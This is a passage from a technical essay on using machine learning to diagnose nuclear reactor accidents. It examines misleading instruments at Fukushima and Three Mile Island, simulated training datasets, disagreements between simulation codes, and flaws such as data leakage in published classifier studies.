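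Worse, the level in the reactor can fall below the point where the vessel pipe enters. Both pipes may then boil down until the only water left in them lies beyond the hot part of the containment. From then on, the gauge compares two columns that no longer change. For Unit 1 the Committee calculated a difference of −67.4 kPa in this state, which the formula converts to a level about 1,850 mm below the top of the fuel. The actual gauge settled at 1,700 mm below the top on 12 March and hardly moved afterwards. By then the reactor might have held no water at that height, although the reading implied that water still covered more than a metre of fuel.

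One clue to the fault was that the indicated water level stayed almost flat for hours or days, when it should have risen as workers injected water and fallen when they did not. The pressure gauge was much more trustworthy. It used the same reference leg, but the same fault could cause an error of at most about 90 kPa, little more than 1% of a boiling water reactor's normal pressure.

### What a program would have received in 2011

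For the first hours, a program at Unit 1 would have received almost no readings. Its output would then have depended on how its developers had chosen to fill in missing values, a choice they can easily make without much thought. If they had carried the last value forward, the input would have continued to show a reactor that had tripped normally and had plenty of water. If they had entered zeros, the input would have been a combination that no simulation contained. In either case the program would probably have produced a label or a forecast, unless its developers had built in a way to withhold one.

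When the level gauge came back on, the program would have had the same false reading as the crew. We think it would probably have accepted that reading because of how it was trained. In a simulation, a physics code calculates the water level in the vessel, and developers usually give that number to the program as the gauge reading, so the program learns from a gauge that never fails. To teach it about boiling in the reference leg, developers would have to simulate the instrument's pipes as well as the reactor.

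A simple calculation could have cast doubt on the water-level gauge. Unit 1 produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so an hour after shutdown its decay heat was 21 to 28 megawatts, enough to boil away about 50 to 65 tonnes of water an hour at operating pressure. Without injection or a working condenser, the water level had to drop quickly, and a gauge that showed the fuel comfortably covered late in the evening was hard to believe. But the calculation could help only someone who knew the condenser had stopped, because anyone who thought it was running had good reason to believe the gauge.

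A program could carry out such a check faster than a tired crew in the dark, but only if its designers built in the heat balance or trained it on cases where a gauge contradicts it. A program that had only learned how readings go together in simulations might not detect the contradiction. Developers could not have used the accident as a clean training example afterwards either, because reconstructions from different physics codes differ from one another and conflict with parts of the investigators' findings.

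### Protecting the core without naming the accident

After Three Mile Island, the NRC made US plants rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. Dunn's memo of 1978 already contained the essential idea. He proposed that operators should be allowed to stop high-pressure injection in two situations only:

- the low-pressure pumps have been delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps can, steadily, for ten minutes
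- pressure is back at its normal value, 2,200 or 2,250 pounds per square inch, and the water leaving the core is no hotter than normal, 605 or 630°F

The rule's two conditions must be alternatives, because low-pressure pumps cannot force water into a circuit at normal pressure. The rule does not mention relief valves, pipe breaks or any other cause. At Three Mile Island, neither condition held when the crew cut the injection, so the rule would have forbidden it. By following the rule, the crew could have saved the core even if they still believed that the relief valve was closed.

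Modern procedures extend this to the whole plant. In Westinghouse's version, someone in the control room repeatedly checks six safety functions in order of importance: that the chain reaction has stopped, the core is being cooled, heat has somewhere to go, the reactor vessel is not at risk of cracking, the containment is sound, and the circuit holds the right amount of water. The crew judge each one from a few measured values. If the water or steam leaving the core is hotter than 1,200°F, for instance, they leave their current procedure and start restoring core cooling. Plants also installed meters that show the subcooling margin.

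A program that names the accident makes the response depend on diagnosis again. Even if the procedures do not require a diagnosis, a wrong one can do harm, because people tend to interpret later readings to fit a diagnosis they have already accepted.

A safer design would report on the safety functions. Some of these reports need no machine learning. For example, the subcooling margin can be calculated from pressure and temperature readings and a table of water's properties, and it is correct even in accidents that nobody has imagined, provided that the readings are right. Learning could be more useful for quantities that the plant cannot measure directly, such as the mass of water left in the circuit or the time until the core is uncovered. Errors in these estimates would still matter, but an estimate that is off by 10% is usually less dangerous than a label that leads to the opposite of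 the correct action.

Symptom-based procedures still require some diagnosis. After a tube rupture, a crew that isolates the wrong steam generator leaves the leak open and loses a good way to remove heat. A classifier could help the crew identify the leaking generator.

They also depend on instruments, and operators at Fukushima lost theirs. By INPO's account, TEPCO's guidance was to vent the containment at its maximum operating pressure if the core was intact, but to wait until nearly twice that pressure if it was damaged. The emergency centre could not establish whether Unit 1's core was intact. It had no containment pressure reading until 23:50, when workers connected a small generator to the instrument and read 600 kPa. Staff applied the guidance for a damaged core. An estimate of core damage at that point might have been a learned system's most valuable contribution, but the system would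 have had to make it from one or two restored gauges, with the level gauge giving misleading readings.

### Crews learn from simulators too

One objection is that human operators are in the same position as the programs. Almost none of them has seen a serious accident, they practise on simulators, and at Three Mile Island a defective simulator helped teach operators there the wrong response. On this view, a society that accepts operators trained on simulators has no clear reason to reject programs trained the same way.

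After Three Mile Island, regulators responded partly by improving operator training, much as developers of learned systems usually try to improve the training data. The NRC's *Task I.A.4* called for more realistic simulators and training on complex events with many combinations of failures and errors. It also aimed to improve operators' diagnostic skill and general knowledge of plant systems, which suggests that the agency did not expect rehearsal alone to be enough. The NRC separately required each shift to have a technical adviser with engineering training who could stand back from the controls and consider the plant as a whole.

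The International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC published in several volumes from 2009, provides the best-known evidence on how trained crews cope with unfamiliar complications. Human reliability analysis (HRA) means estimating how often people will make particular errors, and the study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real crews. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through two versions of a steam generator tube rupture in a research simulator at Halden, Norway.

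The base version was a familiar rupture with the usual signs, including radiation on the steam side. In the complex version, a steam line also broke and the radiation indications were missing, so the crews had to recognise the rupture mainly from the water level in one steam generator. The experimenters gave them more time in this version.

| Task | Crews that did not complete it in time |
|---|---|
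| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator, base version (20 minutes) | 1 of 14 |
| The same, complex version (25 minutes) | 7 of 14 |
| Close the block valve on a leaking relief valve, indicator showing "open" (5 minutes) | 0 of 7 |
| The same, indicator showing "closed" (5 minutes) | 7 of 7 |

The last two rows come from a later stage of the complex version, where the experimenters split the crews into two groups. This stage resembled Three Mile Island on a small scale. It took place nearly thirty years after that accident, and the crews had modern procedures and training that discussed it. Even so, every crew with a misleading indicator missed the leak within the time allowed, while every crew with an accurate indicator dealt with it.

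Seven failures among fourteen crews are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 23% to 77%. The experimenters counted a crew as failing if it missed their short deadline of five minutes, but a crew that took longer could still have found the leak before it did any damage. Real performance could also be worse, because a simulator can't reproduce fear, darkness or radiation. The NRC's SACADA database and South Korea's HuREX cover more crew performance, but they too consist largely of simulator sessions, so the evidence that people are reliable in reactor emergencies has much the same limitation as the evidence for programs.

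The case reports still show differences between people and AI systems. At Davis-Besse, Derivan gave up his first explanation after about 20 minutes. The new arrival at Three Mile Island looked at a temperature that the others had disregarded. The people at Fukushima wired batteries to instruments that had no power, and set out for the reactor building to inspect what the panel no longer showed. In each case someone looked for information beyond the readings in front of them, or gave a neglected reading new weight. A classifier with fixed inputs can't look for new information, and it gives a neglected reading new weight only if its training has prepared it to. People also learn physics and plumbing outside the simulator, so they have some chance of noticing that a simulated lesson doesn't fit. A program that includes a physical model, or a language model that can reason about boiling, may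 have some of this ability, but its designers would need to show that it does.

This point should not be overstated, because Derivan's realisation came after he and four colleagues had stopped the injection, and the crew at Three Mile Island went more than two hours without a similar realisation. Difficult conditions do not explain every lapse, either. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 10 kilometres from Fukushima Daiichi that still had some grid power, crews checked that a replacement source of water worked before they switched to it. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* acknowledges that the crews at Daiichi worked under much greater strain, but still judges their response inappropriate by comparison.

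A learned system does not have to be perfect to improve on a crew, and a program that kept checking the heat balance while the crew was distracted could be very useful. But its developers would need to test it in situations where crews struggle. High accuracy on ordinary tube ruptures would be weak evidence of an improvement, because 13 of the 14 crews at Halden handled the ordinary version in time. A more informative test would be to train the program on data that contain neither missing radiation readings nor a wrong valve indicator, then give it the complex version, which has both.

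## Simulated accidents as training data

Because operating records contain few accidents, developers usually train programs on simulated ones. What a program can learn from them depends on the physics in the simulator and on which accidents the developers chose to simulate.

### How developers make a simulated accident

To simulate an accident, the developer picks an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and sets its size, the reactor's starting power, any further equipment failures and their timing, and sometimes the crew's actions. A physics program calculates the state of the plant over time and saves the pressures, temperatures, flows and water levels at regular intervals. The developer labels the result with the name of the initiating event, changes the settings and runs the program again.

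The developer therefore decides how common each accident is in the training data, and this affects the probabilities that a classifier reports. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of tube ruptures and general transients, and a certain pattern of readings is ten times as common in tube ruptures. A classifier trained on these data will put the probability of a tube rupture at 10 in 11, or 91%. But the US record for pressurised water reactors contains 3 tube ruptures and 1,971 general transients. At those frequencies, the same pattern gives:

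odds of a tube rupture = 10 × 3 / 1,971 ≈ 0.015

That is a probability of about 1.5%. The equal split may still be sensible, because missing a rupture is worse than a false alarm, but a crew should not read the 91% as the chance that a tube has broken.

### Three kinds of simulator

The simplest simulators run on an ordinary PC. Many researchers use PCTRAN, the Personal Computer Transient Analyzer. *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) sets out its equations. PCTRAN treats the core as a single point whose power rises and falls as a whole. It divides the water in the reactor's circuit into two regions with a movable boundary: a mixture of steam and water in the pressurizer, and liquid water everywhere else. This division fits less well when there are pockets of steam in several parts of the circuit, as at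 Three Mile Island. South Korean researchers often use a similar program, the compact nuclear simulator. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* describes it as a simplified one-dimensional model that generates data quickly but cannot simulate all accident phenomena.

Full-scope simulators model nearly every system of one particular plant. System codes split the plant into many connected volumes and calculate the mass, energy and flow in each. RELAP5 covers accidents up to core damage, while MAAP, MELCOR and ASTEC also model melting fuel.

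| | Physics | Speed | What engineers check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTRAN | Core as a point, reactor's circuit as two regions | Up to 16 times real time in the IAEA's version | Published accident histories and analyses, a few quantities at a time |
| Full-scope simulator | All the main systems of one plant | Real time, since people train on it | Records from that plant and, for accidents, more detailed calculations |
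| System code | Many connected volumes | From faster than real time to much slower, depending on the detail | Laboratory experiments and a few plant events |

The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-3.5 governs full-scope simulators in the United States. In steady operation, the simulator's main readings have to agree closely with the plant's. In a transient, they have to move in the expected direction and obey the laws of physics, and the simulator has to set off the same alarms and automatic actions as the plant would. An instructor can push a simulator into conditions that its model does not cover, so the standard requires some means of alerting the instructor when this is about to happen. A script that generates thousands of accidents overnight has no instructor to alert, so its developers would have to build in a similar check.

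PCTRAN has narrower aims. The IAEA's *PCTRAN Generic Pressurized Water Reactor Simulator Exercise Handbook* (2019) recommends the agency's version for teaching and says it is "not intended to be used for any safety analysis purposes". Researchers use PCTRAN for safety analysis anyway. *Thermal-Hydraulic Transient and Containment Response Analysis of a VVER-1200 Reactor* (2026), a preprint, uses it to simulate a Russian-designed reactor that fails to shut down while two large pipes break and the alternating-current power fails. In the results, steam fills the whole core within 80 seconds. The reactor still runs at 71 to 81% of full power between 150 and 300 seconds, and the fuel stays below its temperature limits.

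These results are very unlikely to all be right. The water that cools this type of reactor also slows the neutrons that sustain fission, so a core full of steam should lose nearly all its fission power. If it kept running at 71% with only steam to cool it, the fuel would heat up by tens of degrees a second. The preprint supports its model by comparing the coolant flow with the 1976 safety report for an American plant of a different design, but that comparison could not have revealed the problem. A program trained on runs like this would learn the errors as readily as the correct physics.

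### What the NPPAD dataset contains

Most researchers used to train on private simulations, so nobody could compare their results properly. Qi and colleagues therefore used PCTRAN to build an open dataset, Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data (NPPAD). It contains 1,217 runs of a pressurised water reactor with three cooling loops, under normal operation and 17 types of accident:

- breaks in the reactor's circuit (hot leg or cold leg), in a steam line (inside or outside the containment), in a feedwater line, and in the letdown line that drains water from the circuit for treatment
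- a tube rupture in steam generator A or B
- loss of alternating-current power, a seized coolant pump, a turbine trip, or a sudden loss of electrical load
- unwanted withdrawal or insertion of control rods, dilution of the boron that absorbs neutrons in the water, or failure of the reactor to trip
- a spark that ignites hydrogen

Every run starts at full power, and the fault appears after 20 seconds. The simulator saves a reading every 10 seconds, and a run lasts about 4,000 seconds on average. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) reports that each reading has 96 variables. A text log lists what the plant's systems did during the run. Generating the data took a desktop computer more than 1,350 hours, about as long as the accidents would have lasted.

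Twelve of the accident types have a severity label, such as the area of a break as a percentage of 100 cm², or the fraction of a tube that has ruptured. These types make up nearly all the runs, with about 100 each, apparently one for every percentage point. A 50% break and a 51% break produce almost the same curves, so the data are less varied than the number of runs suggests. The other five types have one run each, as does normal operation, whose run has 302 readings and covers about 50 minutes. Testing a classifier on a type with a single run means splitting that run, so some readings in the test set are only ten seconds away from readings in the training set.

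Qi and colleagues' claim that their list covers almost all possible nuclear accidents seems much too generous. The largest break in the dataset is 100 cm², the area of a round hole about 11 cm across. When the same researchers checked that PCTRAN gave sensible results for a large LOCA, they used a break of 2,300 cm², 23 times as big. No accident in the dataset begins at low power or during a shutdown. None involves a stuck relief valve like the one at Three Mile Island, although PCTRAN can simulate one and the IAEA's handbook has an exercise on it.

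The dataset's most serious omission is accidents that coincide with a failure of the systems meant to control them. Qi and colleagues left these out because there would be too many combinations. The safety systems work in every run except those in which the reactor fails to trip. Like the operating record, the dataset is therefore biased towards accidents that end well, even though this bias would have been easy to avoid with a simulator.

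The evidence that PCTRAN is accurate is also limited. Qi and colleagues compared its simulation with the accident at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 and reported a match, but they had only a few plant readings for comparison and had to assume some of the simulation's input conditions. Unit 1 was also a boiling water reactor, so the comparison did not test the plant model that produced the dataset.

### ASSAS and the cost of better physics

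Better codes take longer to run and produce much more data. *ASSAS* (Stakhanova and Dressner, 2025) describes a European project that is trying to reduce both for ASTEC, a severe-accident code developed in France. ASSAS stands for Artificial Intelligence for the Simulation of Severe Accidents. The project has 14 partners and a budget of €3.7 million, and runs from November 2022 to October 2026.

The partners want to build a prototype severe-accident simulator for a Western type of pressurised water reactor. The simulator has to run in real time for people to operate it, and the ASTEC code is too slow. The partners are therefore simplifying the description of the plant, making the code more efficient, and replacing parts of the calculation, such as those for the reactor vessel, with surrogate models trained on ASTEC's results.

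The partners chose two scenarios for the training data, a station blackout and a medium-sized LOCA, and planned 1,000 runs of each. The runs differ mainly in what the operators do and when. In the blackout, for example, operators may change the mode of the pressurizer's relief valve at any time in about the first seven hours. In the LOCA, they may recover the containment sprays between one and 24 hours after the start. The partners pick the combinations with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly than random sampling does.

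By November 2025 the project had 1,102 runs, of which 1,045 were ready for use. They took up 76.57 terabytes in their original form, or about 70 gigabytes each. All of NPPAD takes up 15 gigabytes.

Even with good sampling, 1,000 runs cover the possibilities thinly. Nine quantities vary in the blackout. Splitting each one's range in half gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, or about two runs for each. Splitting the ranges into quarters gives 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, nearly all of which have no runs. A surrogate can fill such gaps well where the plant responds smoothly. It will probably do worse near a threshold, where a small delay can change the outcome, such as whether the vessel fails.

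The partners also ruled out sequences in which the pumps that supply the reactor's circuit start before the relief valve changes mode. Assuming this order is reasonable for a crew following its guidance, but a surrogate trained on their runs has no examples of a crew that starts the pumps first.

### How engineers check the codes

Engineers can't melt down a power reactor to test a simulation code, so they run experiments in smaller facilities. Some tests isolate one process, such as how fast steam and water escape through a hole. Others reproduce the whole cooling circuit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) archives data from both kinds, including full-scale discharge tests from Marviken in Sweden and a long series from LOFT, a small American reactor in which experimenters caused real losses of coolant. The archive also has data from a real steam generator tube rupture at the Doel 2 plant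 in Belgium.

A scaled facility can't reproduce everything at once. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, part of the ROSA programme, has the full height of a pressurised water reactor but only 1/48 of its volume. The height determines how strongly gravity drives water around the circuit. Keeping it means shrinking the cross-section to 1/48 and the diameter to about one seventh (√48 ≈ 6.9). A cylinder's wall area per litre of contents is proportional to 1/diameter, so each litre of water touches about seven times as much metal as in the plant. During a loss of coolant, heat from the extra metal boils off water that would have stayed liquid in a real reactor.

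Engineers deal with such distortions by modelling the test facility itself, distortions included, and checking whether the code predicts the experimental result. If the code does this for facilities of several sizes, they have some reason to trust it at full size. This argument is good for the early part of a LOCA, which many experiments have covered, some of them at full scale.

The argument is much weaker once fuel melts. Experiments such as CORA in Germany and PHEBUS in France heated bundles of at most a few dozen fuel rods, while a large reactor core has around 40,000 or more. A small bundle can show how the metal around the fuel reacts with steam and how rods begin to melt, but not how a hundred tonnes of fuel collapses. For pressurised and boiling water reactors, the only full-scale evidence comes from Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi. Code developers have already used Three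 Mile Island to build their models, so it can't serve as an independent test of them.

### How far the codes disagree

After the Fukushima accident, analysts used the simulation codes MAAP and MELCOR to calculate what had come out of Unit 1's reactor vessel, so they could estimate how far molten fuel had spread beneath it. The two codes gave significantly different results. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reported in *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014) that they disagreed on the pressure in the vessel when its bottom failed, how much of the material that fell out was molten, how hot it was, and how fast it fell.

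Some of the disagreement between the MELCOR and MAAP simulations came from their inputs. The two teams had made different assumptions about the isolation condenser, the amount of water in the plant, and whether a relief valve or a steam line failed. Analysts then gave both codes the same simplified version of the accident, and important differences remained. One cause was how each code treats a collapsed core. MELCOR lets steam keep flowing through the debris, while MAAP can simulate a crust that steam has to go around. This affects how much steam reaches the hot metal, and therefore how much hydrogen forms and for how long.

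According to *MAAP-MELCOR Crosswalk Phase 1 Study*, these differences do not necessarily matter for the main results of a risk assessment, but can matter more in studies of what crews should do. For instance, the codes differ on how quickly a crew can recover a damaged core. This is a problem for reinforcement learning in severe accidents, because a program trained on one code may learn a strategy that fails in the other.

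A larger comparison found similar problems. In the NEA's *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2021), teams from eight countries first simulated six days of the accident in all three damaged reactors:

| Reactor | Where the first calculations agreed | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | The whole core melted and breached the vessel | The amount of hydrogen produced |
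| Units 2 and 3 | The core was damaged | The extent of the damage, where the fuel ended up, and whether the vessel was breached |

The codes' results therefore differed even on whether the reactor vessels of Units 2 and 3, the most important barrier still holding the fuel, had failed. This was partly because of the codes' models and partly because nobody knew exactly how much water had reached those reactors. In a second phase, teams from 11 countries simulated about three weeks of the accident and also compared their calculations with measurements and findings from the site. They concluded that both vessels had failed, although the timing remained uncertain.

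Simulation results also depend on the person running the code. De la Rosa Blul and colleagues (2018) simulated the same two-inch pipe break with ASTEC and MAAP, partly to find out which differences came from the codes and which from their users' choices. Users can also adjust a calculation to match a known outcome. In one MELCOR reconstruction of Unit 1, analysts imposed a steam-line break at 6.1 hours because that best matched the plant's data. This is a legitimate way to reconstruct a past accident, but it can't be used to simulate a future one, which has no plant data to match.

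### Which errors more runs can reduce

For a forecasting program, the error at a real plant has two parts:

plant − forecast = (plant − code) + (code − forecast)

Suppose the core of a real reactor would be uncovered after 45 minutes, the simulation code calculates 60, and the AI program trained on the code's output forecasts 62. Training on more simulation runs can remove the two minutes of error that the program adds, but not the 15 minutes that come from the code.

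| Source of the gap | Whether more runs help |
|---|---|
| Approximate physics | Not with the same code and settings. Varying uncertain constants or using several codes helps if the truth lies within their range. |
| User choices | Only if different people build the plant models |
| Idealised sensors | Yes, if developers add noise, delays and failures |
| Plant ageing | Yes, if the runs cover the wear found at the plant |
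| Missing human actions | Yes, for actions the developers think to include |
| Scenarios nobody thought to sample | No |

Sensors are probably the easiest of these to improve. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* points out that real plant data may be noisier than simulated data, and developers can add noise to finished runs without rerunning the physics simulation. They can also simulate instrument failures, but they have to know how instruments fail. Random noise would not have prepared a program for the water gauge at Fukushima, which gave a steady, plausible and wrong reading.

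Ageing is also manageable, at least in part. PCTRAN calculates the heat that passes through a steam generator as:

heat = heat transfer coefficient × tube area × (reactor water temperature − boiling temperature on the steam side)

Plants plug worn tubes to prevent leaks. If a plant has plugged 10% of them, the tube area falls to 90% of the original, and transferring the same heat requires a temperature difference about 11% larger. A program trained on data from a new plant could mistake that larger difference for the start of a fault. Developers can vary the tube area in their simulation runs, and plant staff know how many tubes have been plugged.

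Approximate physics is harder to deal with because simulation codes rely on shared experiments and assumptions, so they can be wrong in the same direction. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island crews could not have shown the pressurizer level rising while pressure fell, whatever its settings.

### Whether simulation has ended the shortage of data

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) claim that mature digital twins (detailed simulations of real equipment) "have eliminated data scarcity". They trained a small language model to move control rods, using up to 100,000 examples from the KOMODO reactor simulator.

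They are right about volume, since no plant could supply 100,000 examples like these, and the model's errors on other simulated cases shrank as the number of examples grew. But each example consists of only eight numbers: the starting power, the target power and six rod settings. The full set therefore contains 800,000 numbers, about as many as 21 average runs from NPPAD.

The examples also cover very little of what can happen in a reactor. Every one starts at the same power with the rods in the same positions, and the task is always a single change of power in a reactor with no faults. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their abstract that the work does not yet address abnormal operation or sensor faults. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that data are no longer scarce, because data on abnormal operation are the scarcest.

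The results also do not show that the simulations accurately represent a real plant. The researchers adapted their model to a second simulator, PyRK, which treats the core as a single point. Its success there is evidence that the method works with more than one simulator, but not that it works on a reactor. A better test for emergency work would be to train a program on simulated tube ruptures and then give it the recording from Doel 2. A single event could not establish that the program is reliable, but it could expose an error that another 100,000 simulations would repeat.

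## Experiments in identifying the accident

Researchers have built many programs that name an accident from instrument readings, and most of the reported accuracies are well above 90%. Nearly all of these scores come from tests on simulated accidents that closely resemble the training data. Few experiments have changed the plant, the instruments or the type of accident between training and testing. In some that did, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

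### From readings to probabilities

A diagnostic classifier works on a window of recent readings that moves forward as new ones arrive. If a plant supplies 26 readings every second and the window is two minutes long, the classifier receives a table of 26 × 120 = 3,120 numbers. Developers first rescale each reading, usually to between 0 and 1, so that a flow of thousands of tonnes an hour does not outweigh a pressure of 15 megapascals. A neural network then passes the numbers through several layers of weighted sums, using weights it learned in training, and produces one score for each label.

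A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

Suppose the scores are 4 for a LOCA, 2 for a tube rupture and 0 for a steam-line break. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. An unfamiliar event with scores of −6, −8 and −10 would produce the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 86.7% reflects how well "LOCA" fits relative to the other two labels, so it can be high even when all three fit badly.

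### From early networks to transformers

Neural networks for this task date from the early 1990s. In one of the first, Horiguchi and colleagues used 49 plant readings to distinguish 100 causes of abnormal behaviour, according to *A convolutional neural network model for abnormality diagnosis* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2021). Later researchers tried support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, and then recurrent networks, which process readings in order and carry a memory from one step to the next. Kang (2017) designed a recurrent network to diagnose severe accidents and compared it with a traditional system of hand-written rules. Convolutional networks slide small filters over the data to pick out local patterns, and transformers learn how much weight each part of the window should give to every other part.

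Lee, Lee and Lee's own program treats the plant's condition as a picture. They took 1,004 readings from a full-scope simulator of the APR1400, a South Korean reactor, added 20 zeros and arranged them in a 32-by-32-pixel square. A second square holds the change in each reading over the previous five seconds. The program has to recognise normal operation and ten abnormal events, such as a leaking relief valve, within 30 seconds. The abnormal events are mostly milder than the accidents in other studies, and harder to tell apart.

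Without the second square, 44% of the moments the program labelled normal were abnormal. Adding it reduced that figure to 2%, with an overall accuracy of 99.95%.

That last number slightly overstates the program's accuracy. Lee, Lee and Lee score each of the 11 labels as a separate yes-or-no question and average the results. A program that picked labels at random would score about 83% on this measure, because the right answer to most of the questions is "no". Their program scores 99.75% on the ordinary measure, the share of samples given the right label, which is still excellent but is an error rate about five times as high.

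Scores this high leave newer designs little room to improve on similar tests. Ranking programs by accuracy would also mean little, because most teams test on their own simulated accidents. Some recent work has therefore turned to harder problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, a 2025 review, describes a diagnostic system that can recognise unknown faults and stays accurate when the readings are noisy.

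### A typical study

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, used a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor with three cooling loops. They simulated a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a main steam-line break and a steam generator tube rupture, each in 20 sizes from 2.5% to 50%. Every run started at full power, the fault began after 40 seconds, and the run ended after 15 minutes. The researchers recorded 26 readings every second, added random noise to imitate real instruments, and used a two-minute window.

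Their network combines temporal convolution (filters that look only at the past), self-attention (the weighting method used in transformers) and a residual block, a shortcut around some layers that makes deep networks easier to train. They compared it with simpler designs:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | 92.5% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 93.3% |
| Temporal convolution alone | 94.7% |
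| Temporal convolution with self-attention | 98.0% |
| The full network | 98.8% |

The simpler networks most often went wrong by labelling tube ruptures as LOCAs, which look much the same early on.

How serious a 1.2% error rate is depends on how the errors are distributed. The study's sample counts fit 61 runs of 900 seconds, or 54,900 seconds in all, and 1.2% of that is about 660 seconds. The same error rate could mean that the program was 11 seconds late in identifying each of the 60 accidents, which would hardly matter, or that it misdiagnosed a single accident for 11 minutes.

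False alarms are another concern. Fang and colleagues define recall as the share of fault-free samples that the program labels correctly, and report 98.0%. If that rate held, a program that checked a healthy plant once a second would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day. Designers could require a label to persist for some time before an alarm sounds, but that would add to the delay the window already causes. When a fault begins at 40 seconds, the first complete two-minute window ends 80 seconds later.

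All the simulated accidents also occur in the first of the three loops, so the program never has to identify which steam generator is leaking, which is what a crew most needs to know after a tube rupture. We also expect it to do worse on a rupture in the second loop, because the pattern would be absent from its training data, even though an engineer would see the same accident in a different place.

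### When test data leaks into training

Data leakage means that information from the test set has reached the training set, so the test no longer measures performance on new cases. It happens easily with windows. Two neighbouring two-minute windows, one second apart, share 119 of their 120 seconds. If developers cut all their runs into windows, shuffle them and use 60% for training, the chance that at least one immediate neighbour of a test window is in the training set is:

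1 − 0.4² = 84%

For the ten nearest windows, five on each side, the chance is above 99.9%. A program could then do well by memorizing each accident and matching the test window to its near-copy.

The usual remedy is to assign whole runs to either training or testing. Fang and colleagues used 60% of their data for training, 20% for validation (checking progress during development) and 20% for testing, but they do not say whether they divided it by run. They list this division before cutting the data into windows, which would prevent the worst overlap if they followed that order. But they seem to have had only one full run of normal operation, which they would have had to split to include it in all three sets. If they split the accident runs too, the training and test sets contained parts of the same accidents.

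The study also contradicts itself on how the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. In one place it says they compared settings by error on the validation data, and in another by accuracy on the test data. The second method would make the final score somewhat too high, because they would have picked settings that happened to suit the test data.

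Mena, Borrelli and Kerby (2022) collected more than 30,000 reactor states from a simulator, covering normal operation and four kinds of transient. They trained six models on a random half of these states. All six scored above 95%, and two of the simplest, a decision tree and logistic regression, did best. These results could mean that the transients were easy to tell apart. But if the states came from continuous runs, most test states had a neighbour from the same run in the training half, and the scores would have been high even if the transients were hard to tell apart.

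Lee, Lee and Lee cut 3,300 simulated scenarios into 82,500 samples, 25 from each, and set aside 10% "of all samples" for the test. They say the test shows how the program performs in scenarios it never trained on. If they drew the samples individually, as their description suggests, practically every scenario in the test also had samples in the training data.

Li, Li and Qiu (2022), in *Post-hoc Interpretability Based Parameter Selection*, did divide their data by whole accident. They simulated 346 LOCAs in the HPR1000, another Chinese design, and kept 70 for the test. The program had to decide whether the break was in a hot leg, which carries water out of the reactor vessel, or a cold leg, which carries it back in. It was right 96.9% of the time. Of the two older designs they ran on the same cases, a network modelled on Basu and Bartlett's work from the 1990s scored 90.5%, and one modelled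 on Lee, Lee and Lee's scored 94.9%. The gap between the oldest design and the newest is only about four or five accidents in 70.

Even when the data are divided by run, the test runs differ only slightly from the training runs. In Fang and colleagues' data, the break sizes are apparently 2.5 percentage points apart, so a program tested on a 25% break has probably trained on breaks of 22.5% or 27.5%. Training on breaks up to 30% and testing on larger ones would be a harder test.

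### Noise and faulty instruments

Li, Li and Qiu's test used clean, complete readings. In a follow-up study, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, added noise to the readings and blanked out parts of them. They gave the three kinds of network the same task, hot leg or cold leg:

| Network | Clean readings, new accidents (accuracy) | Disturbed readings, known accidents (F1) |
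|---|---|---|
| 1990s design | 90.5% | 59.8% |
| Convolutional | 94.9% | 65.6% |
| Li, Li and Qiu's network | 96.9% | 66.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because F1 combines how many cases of a class the program finds with how often it is right when it names that class, and the second study used a new set of 356 simulations. But with only two labels, guessing would score around 50%, so the disturbance removed most of the programs' ability to tell the two classes apart.

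Li, Qiu and colleagues then tried to remedy this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short summary and tries to rebuild the original from it. They trained it to reproduce clean records from damaged ones, so that the summary would keep what identifies the accident and drop the noise. A separate classifier used the summary as its input. The best F1 score rose to 92.7%, and the lowest typical error in the estimated break size fell from about 2.9 to 0.3, presumably in centimetres.

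This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. The researchers trained the program on all 356 accidents and tested it on the same 356 with new noise and new gaps. They argue that this is valid because no test record had appeared in training in exactly that form. We disagree, at least if the aim is to know how the program handles a new accident. The result shows that it can recognise a familiar accident through bad data, but not whether it can recognise a break of a size it has never trained on when the readings are also damaged.

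The gaps were also easier to handle than those in a real emergency. The program blanks out readings in 20-second blocks, chosen at random across 38 instruments and 100 seconds. With 40% of the blocks missing, the chance that a given instrument is blank for all 100 seconds is about 0.4⁵, or 1%, so nearly every instrument still supplies some readings. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, the whole panel went dark at once and stayed dark for hours.

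*A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* compares two ways of replacing readings from instruments that fail for the whole accident. The first estimates the missing reading from the other instruments with a large set of decision trees. The second uses a recurrent network in which the last good reading gradually loses influence, which is more sensible than carrying that reading forward indefinitely.

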